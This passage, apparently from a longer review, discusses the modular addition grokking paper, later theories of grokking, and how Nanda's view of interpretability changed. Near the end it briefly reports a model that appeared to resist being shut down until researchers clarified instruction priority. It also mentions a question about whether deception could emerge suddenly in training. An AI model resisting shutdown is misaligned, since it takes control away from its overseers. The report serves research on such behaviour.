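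Networks trained without weight decay never grokked, and their excluded loss did not rise, so the circuit apparently never started to form. Weight decay therefore seems to drive the whole transition, including the long period when test loss does not change. Less weight decay slowed grokking, with a sixtyfold delay at 0.01, but did not prevent it. Nanda and Lieberum reason that any non-zero amount favours the solution with smaller weights, and a smaller amount favours it less strongly.

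Nanda and colleagues also tried replacing weight decay with other kinds of regularisation. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, produced grokking in all three runs at each of two settings (dropping 20% or 50% of the neurons), but the resulting networks' embeddings were not sparse in the Fourier basis. An ℓ1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each weight and tends to push many weights to zero, never produced grokking. Nanda and colleagues suggest this is because Fourier multiplication is distributed across many neurons, which an ℓ1 penalty discourages.

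A later experiment fits this suggestion well. In *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani applied an ℓ1 penalty to the embedding and unembedding in the Fourier basis, which encourages the network to use few frequencies. Their networks trained without grokking and up to three times faster. Because the experiment changed the training itself, it supports the Fourier account of the delay more strongly than curves from a single run can.

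Grokking also disappears when there is too much training data, but the threshold depends on the network. For the paper's transformers it was about 60% of the pairs, whereas *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* uses 75% of the pairs and a weight decay of 2 to induce grokking in its simpler two-layer networks.

### Later explanations

Vikrant Varma and colleagues, in *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency* (2023), developed the idea that memorising and generalising circuits compete into a testable theory. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Only the memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, so above some critical amount of data, weight decay favours the generalising circuit.

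This is close to the paper's own account, where "simpler" already meant having smaller weights at the same train loss, but it adds two predictions. First, if a grokked network continues training on fewer examples than the critical amount, memorising becomes the more efficient solution again and test accuracy should collapse ("ungrokking"). Second, near the critical amount, the two circuits are about equally efficient, so a network may generalise late but only partly ("semi-grokking"). An account fitted to known curves could easily have got these predictions wrong, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, that experiments confirmed both effects.

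Efficiency explains why the network eventually settles on the general solution, but not why it memorises first. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) address this with a proof for a simpler network, which has one hidden layer, no attention, and neurons that square their input. Early in training, such a network behaves approximately like a kernel method, which judges new inputs by their similarity to training examples under a fixed rule. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary labels, so a rule chosen before seeing the data would have to suit every possible relabelling. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that a kernel method with this symmetry cannot generalise unless it sees at least a constant fraction of all possible examples, however large the modulus.

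Once the network starts to learn new features, it needs far less data. If it fits the training set while keeping its largest weight small, it can generalise from a number of examples that grows roughly as $P^{5/3}$, out of $P^2$ possible pairs. In their experiments, the similarity rule hardly changed until the network had fitted its training data, and then changed drastically. This matches the paper's order of events, in which circuit formation follows memorisation. Adjusting the size of the starting weights could remove the delay, so the late jump is not a fixed property of the task.

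In Mohamadi and colleagues' account, the later phase can come from explicit regularisation or from an implicit bias of the training method. This is broader than the paper's finding that its networks needed weight decay or a substitute. Lucas Prieto and colleagues challenged that finding more directly in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025). They observed that after a network has memorised its data, training mostly scales up the logits without changing any answers. Rounding errors then reduce the gradient to zero, and learning stops. Networks grokked without regularisation when the researchers replaced the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, with a version less prone to this failure.

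On this view, weight decay is one way to keep the logits small enough for learning to continue. This is consistent with the three phases, which describe a run with weight decay, but it means that "no grokking without regularisation" is a result about particular training set-ups. Rounding may not fully explain the paper's failed runs, though, because Nanda's training code computed the loss in float64, where rounding becomes a problem much later.

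### Measuring progress in advance

Calculating restricted and excluded loss requires the key frequencies, which come from the finished network and differ from seed to seed. Nanda and colleagues mention that one could instead compute excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and take the largest value. The analyst then needn't know which frequencies the network will learn, but still has to know that it will use waves to add. Both measures also lack a threshold that would indicate when test loss will fall. A rising excluded loss shows only that a circuit is forming, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory that would predict the timing.

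Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, propose a measure that needs no Fourier analysis. It is the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers,

$$\mathrm{MED} = \frac1P\sum_{i=0}^{P-1}\lVert \phi(i+1)-\phi(i)\rVert ,$$

where φ(*i*) is the embedding of *i* and φ(*P*) means φ(0). They report that it changes almost exactly as test loss does. In their theory, weight decay spreads the embeddings out evenly, and sparse Fourier components are an indirect sign of that evenness.

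MED is easy to compute, but the reasoning behind it fits the paper's network poorly. The inputs are unordered labels, so there is no reason to expect the embeddings of 70 and 71 to move closer together. On the circle for frequency 52, consecutive numbers are 166° apart. With all five key frequencies weighted equally, the distance between consecutive numbers is about 17% greater than the root-mean-square distance between two different numbers. If MED falls in such a network, it is more likely because weight decay is shrinking all the embeddings.

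Gu and colleagues argue more convincingly that weight decay is not sufficient and that the choice of training pairs limits how high test accuracy can go. To take an extreme example, if no training pair contained the number 70, the network could not learn where to put it on any circle. Nanda and colleagues varied how many pairs the network saw but drew them at random, so their experiments could not reveal the effect of choosing particular pairs.

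Researchers have made less progress in predicting changes in a model's behaviour than in explaining them. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all researchers who show that internal changes precede changes in behaviour still do so by working backwards from a finished model, as in the paper. They know of no published system that tracks measures of these internal changes during a large training run and intervenes when one leaves its expected range.

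## Nanda's later judgement and how it has held up

About a year after the paper came out, Nanda reviewed his own work as part of LessWrong's annual review, in which the forum's users reassess older posts. He commented under his write-up with Lieberum, covering both the write-up and the paper. According to *Vote in the LessWrong review*, users spent a month reviewing the posts of 2022 before voting opened on 15 January 2024. Nanda mentions that the paper, which he and colleagues first posted on 12 January 2023, had gathered over 100 citations in less than a year, so his review very probably dates from December 2023 or early January 2024.

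Nanda wrote that he had felt insecure about the paper for a while but now thought it was one of the coolest pieces of research he had done. He also thought people often overrated it. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, the forum's voters ranked the write-up 31st among the 161 posts that ended with a positive score.

### What he valued

Nanda thought the main achievement was showing that researchers can recover a nontrivial, unexpected algorithm from a trained network. He found the algorithm and the explanation of grokking much less interesting. The later dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms does not undermine this achievement, because both sides describe the networks in terms of the same waves.

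He also valued the paper for drawing people into the field. By his count it was the joint first paper on mechanistic interpretability at a top machine learning conference, and at least one junior researcher he had mentored entered the field because of it. He discounted the citations, since many papers cite it only to show that the field exists. He was unsure how much recruitment the field needed, and thought some of its effort might do more good elsewhere in AI safety. By July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him, the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and Nanda thought it was probably too popular relative to other safety research.

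Nanda has never presented the work as a large contribution to safety. When a reader of the 2022 write-up called it some of the most significant alignment work in recent years, he replied that he wouldn't count it as such. He had also admitted in the write-up that he thought of the safety rationale afterwards.

### How he did the research

In an AXRP interview recorded while the paper was under review, Nanda said he had stared at the weights for a week and a half before he understood the algorithm, then spent another week or two refining his account. The algorithm seemed obvious to him only afterwards. He knew of a DeepMind researcher who had found it independently, and took this as a sign that finding it had not required a unique flash of insight.

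Nanda's general method was to start from something puzzling about deep learning, train a small network that shows it, reverse-engineer that network exhaustively and use the result to explain the puzzle. He concentrated on the finished network, and his account of training followed from that analysis.

In the self-review, Nanda calls his choice of problem half accidental. Grokking already interested people outside interpretability, and the network was unusually easy to study because it was small and had a clean mathematical task. The success proves that reverse-engineering can work, but such a favourable case is a poor guide to how often it will.

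Submitting the paper to a conference was Nanda's first serious experience of peer review. He wrote that the process made the writing, ideas and experiments much clearer, and that Chan did almost all of that work. But it also meant moving some of the speculation he liked best to an appendix, and he found the academic conventions tedious. He thinks conference publication probably accounts for less than half of the paper's effect on the field, and that a Twitter thread with 300,000 views did much more to make people aware of it.

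The submission also shaped how the paper presents its results. Nanda said on AXRP that he found the emphasis on progress measures less compelling than other framings, though it suited academic expectations better. The measures do not predict when a network will grok, but Nanda had roughly tried to forecast it another way. He took the two main directions in which the logits varied over training, extrapolated from epoch 8,000, and predicted grokking at epoch 11,000. As he remembered it, the network grokked at about 10,500. However, he had calculated those directions from the whole run, including the part he was trying to predict, and the method failed when he used only the earlier epochs.

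### Arithmetic in language models

Nanda thinks the work is overrated partly because its techniques are very specific to modular addition and not much use on real models. He did hope they would prove relevant to how language models add, and had given some reasons on AXRP. A small transformer trained on ordinary addition also seemed to use only a few frequencies. And language models read text in chunks called tokens, which at the time often held about two digits of a number, so adding two tokens is roughly addition modulo 100. He said that if language models used his algorithm, it would be strong evidence that toy models are worth studying.

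Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested the idea on GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, three language models with six to eight billion weights. The models added pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, with accuracies of 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. In all three, the vector for a number *a* was close to

$$C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100,$$

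where *C* is a fitted matrix. Each number therefore has a position on a straight line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a helix. The line is necessary because all four periods divide 100. The sum of 70 and 50 is 120, which lies exactly where 20 does on every circle.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's vector with the helix version of the right number's vector, and measured how much the logit for the right answer rose. At the most effective layer, it rose by 7.21 on average. Copying in the right number's full vector raised it by 8.34, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility does not explain the result.

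GPT-J's calculation also follows the outline of the clock algorithm. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the two helices to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the angles, and they point out that the 2023 paper had the same gap. A pizza network also ends up with waves in the sum, so their evidence for circles is stronger than their evidence for the clock. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama than in the other two models. On some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than a generic summary of the same size, which suggests that the models represent numbers in other ways too.

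*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) adds causal evidence that Llama uses waves in addition. It trained probes, which are simple readers of a model's activations, to pick out these waves, then used the probes to alter them while Llama answered questions about cyclic concepts, which wrap around as the days of the week do. Encoding a different number in the waves steered the answer towards that number. The waves had periods such as 2, 5 and 10 on every task, whereas Nanda's network fits its waves to the modulus. Llama apparently does ordinary base-10 addition even when the question calls for modular addition.

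*Convergent Evolution* (2026) helps explain when circles form. In networks trained on addition from scratch, their formation depended on how the tokenizer split numbers. If an answer takes several tokens, the network must compute each one as a sum modulo 1000, and circular representations appear. If the answer fits into one token, several strategies work, and the representation varied randomly with the optimiser. This supports Nanda's reasoning about tokens, with a modulus of 1000 instead of 100.

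Other researchers describe arithmetic in language models quite differently. Nikankin and colleagues, as summarised in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), argue that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons detect simple facts such as whether the result is divisible by 5. *Modular Arithmetic* itself reports separate circuits for separate digit positions. These findings are partly compatible with circles, since the response of a neuron that detects multiples of 5 repeats every five numbers, and a number's last digit is its position on the circle of period 10. Researchers disagree over whether such pieces form one coherent algorithm, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account as an open problem.

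Nanda's hope has therefore come partly true. Language models do use waves to add, but nobody has recovered the complete calculation from one. His reservation about the techniques has also held up, since they have proved useful mainly where numbers are involved. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), for example, checked toy networks for modular arithmetic by discarding everything in the neurons' activity except its mean and five Fourier components. It also trained networks on addition together with a maximum task, but applied this check only to the addition.

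### Grokking and the way language models learn

Nanda also warned against treating grokking as a key to how language models learn, because it occurs only in a narrow range of settings and after a great many passes over the same data. The later experiments that removed the delay support his warning.

Some readers still draw the larger lesson. In *Grokking Modular Addition*, a notebook that replicates the paper, Balcells (2024) asks whether the ability to deceive might also emerge suddenly during training. Nanda thinks it more plausible that something like "true reasoning" consists of many circuits, which may each form suddenly but at different times, so a model would not grok it all at once.

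The best evidence that circuits form abruptly in real models comes from induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed last time. They form in a short stretch of training, and Nanda and his former colleagues at Anthropic found them in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion weights. On AXRP, Nanda guessed that most circuits form abruptly. By the time of his self-review, he wanted much more evidence from real models.

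### From toy networks to real ones

Nanda wrote that people who admire the paper often underestimate how much harder real models are, including single-layer language models. He had conceded on AXRP that all the evidence was consistent with the field's methods failing completely beyond some threshold of difficulty.

Later work suggests that even small networks can be hard to understand. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* reverse-engineered networks with one hidden layer that combine rearrangements of five or six objects, but reported that it was extremely difficult to be confident in the conclusions even in such a simple setting. Anthropic's interpretability researchers had less success with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They wrote in Transformer Circuits Thread that the neurons looked inscrutable as soon as the network had a hidden layer, and they eventually moved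 on to language models. Besides being small, Nanda's network performed a task with an exact mathematical structure, which gave him a natural set of coordinates.

Further problems arise in a small language model, where two methods gave noticeably different accounts of a very simple skill. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* revisits a task that Hanna and colleagues partly explained in GPT-2 Small in 2023. The model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna's group found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire, an interpretability company, approximated the model's MLPs with about 590,000 simpler features and again found some that promote large numbers, as well as some that track whether a number is odd or even. But the most influential feature for the continuation 18 depended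 little on the starting year, and could promote 62 as the end of a war that began in 90. Goodfire selected its features using a single sentence, which may account for some of the difference.

Nanda's other reservation was that research on toy algorithmic tasks was "largely played out", because the field no longer needed proof that such reverse-engineering is possible. He made an exception for toy tasks that capture something important about real models. The addition experiments in *Convergent Evolution* fit that exception well because they isolate the effect of tokenisation, which would be difficult in a finished language model.

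### Whether others built on it

In the self-review, Nanda listed four papers he liked that built substantially on the modular addition paper's results or drew on them: *A Toy Model of Universality*, *The Clock and the Pizza*, *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization* and *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency*. Yet in a 2024 list of recommended reading, he wrote that nothing important in mechanistic interpretability had "properly built on" the modular addition paper. In the same entry, he praised its "gorgeous results" and called it perhaps the only truly rigorous reverse-engineering.

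A commenter who had entered the field because of the paper objected to the last claim. They considered the clock and pizza paper comparably rigorous, and pointed to newer work that uses an account of a network's mechanism to prove limits on its error. One example explains how pizza networks double an angle. Nanda accepted the criticism and changed his wording to "one of the most". He hadn't read the newer papers closely enough to recommend them, so he linked to the comment. He added that he had copied the claim from an earlier post, so the whole entry may be older than 2024.

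The two judgements are easier to reconcile if "important" means important for understanding real models. All four papers on his earlier list study grokking or small networks with mathematical tasks. Within that area, people clearly did build on the work. One of the researchers behind the circuit efficiency paper said that it elaborated and confirmed the theory in the 2023 paper. The stronger statement became hard to defend in 2025, when Kantamneni and Tegmark used the clock algorithm as their starting hypothesis for three language models.

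### Away from complete explanations

In early 2023, Nanda responded to the objection that neural networks are fundamentally impossible to interpret by saying that the task seemed "completely doable". By July 2025 he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer AI models fully. He told Wiblin that he used to see a low chance of an enormous benefit from interpretability, but now saw a high chance of a medium one, with interpretability as one safeguard among several. In Wiblin's summary, Nanda thinks the obstacles are too great to overcome before companies deploy systems with human-level abilities.

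His way of working had changed too. When a model appeared to resist being shut down, his team first read the reasoning it had written before acting. The model seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing its task, the resistance disappeared, so they never needed to examine the model's internals. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presented this more practical approach as his team's general direction, with progress measured on tasks that researchers can test on current models.

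Nanda's change of direction is about what can be achieved in large models in the time available. It weakens the case for treating the modular addition result as the first step towards equally complete accounts of larger models, but it doesn't undermine the result itself.

### The videos and notebook as teaching

The first of Nanda's videos had 4,379 views and 109 likes at one undated count, far fewer than the 300,000 views of his Twitter thread, though watching a coding tutorial of more than half an hour takes far more effort than reading a thread. The videos make up for the sparse explanations in the TransformerLens notebook.

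People can also learn this material without the video. Balcells and a fellow student replicated the paper in 2024 as an optional part of ARENA, a course in AI safety engineering, and found it harder than the rest of the course. The idea Balcells found most interesting, and hard to grasp, was to view a neuron's outputs as a 113 by 113 grid, which makes the periodic patterns visible. He learned from the exercise, but he worked from the course's materials and a saved training run, so his experience does not test the video format. Bau Lab, a research group, uses the paper as the first of three readings on its teaching page about grokking.

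The experiment is also quick to repeat. 575-lab reports that a full run takes about 21 minutes on one graphics processor, or roughly three hours on an ordinary processor, which makes it practical for learners to change the set-up and see what happens. One user extended a demo notebook with other activation functions and learning rates, and ran further tests that a reader suggested. Raising the learning rate fivefold removed the spikes in the loss and made the network learn faster, while halving it prevented the network from converging. In animations of the networks' internals, most of the visible change seemed to happen quickly during cleanup. The earlier, gradual change, which the excluded loss metric reveals, is easy to miss by eye.
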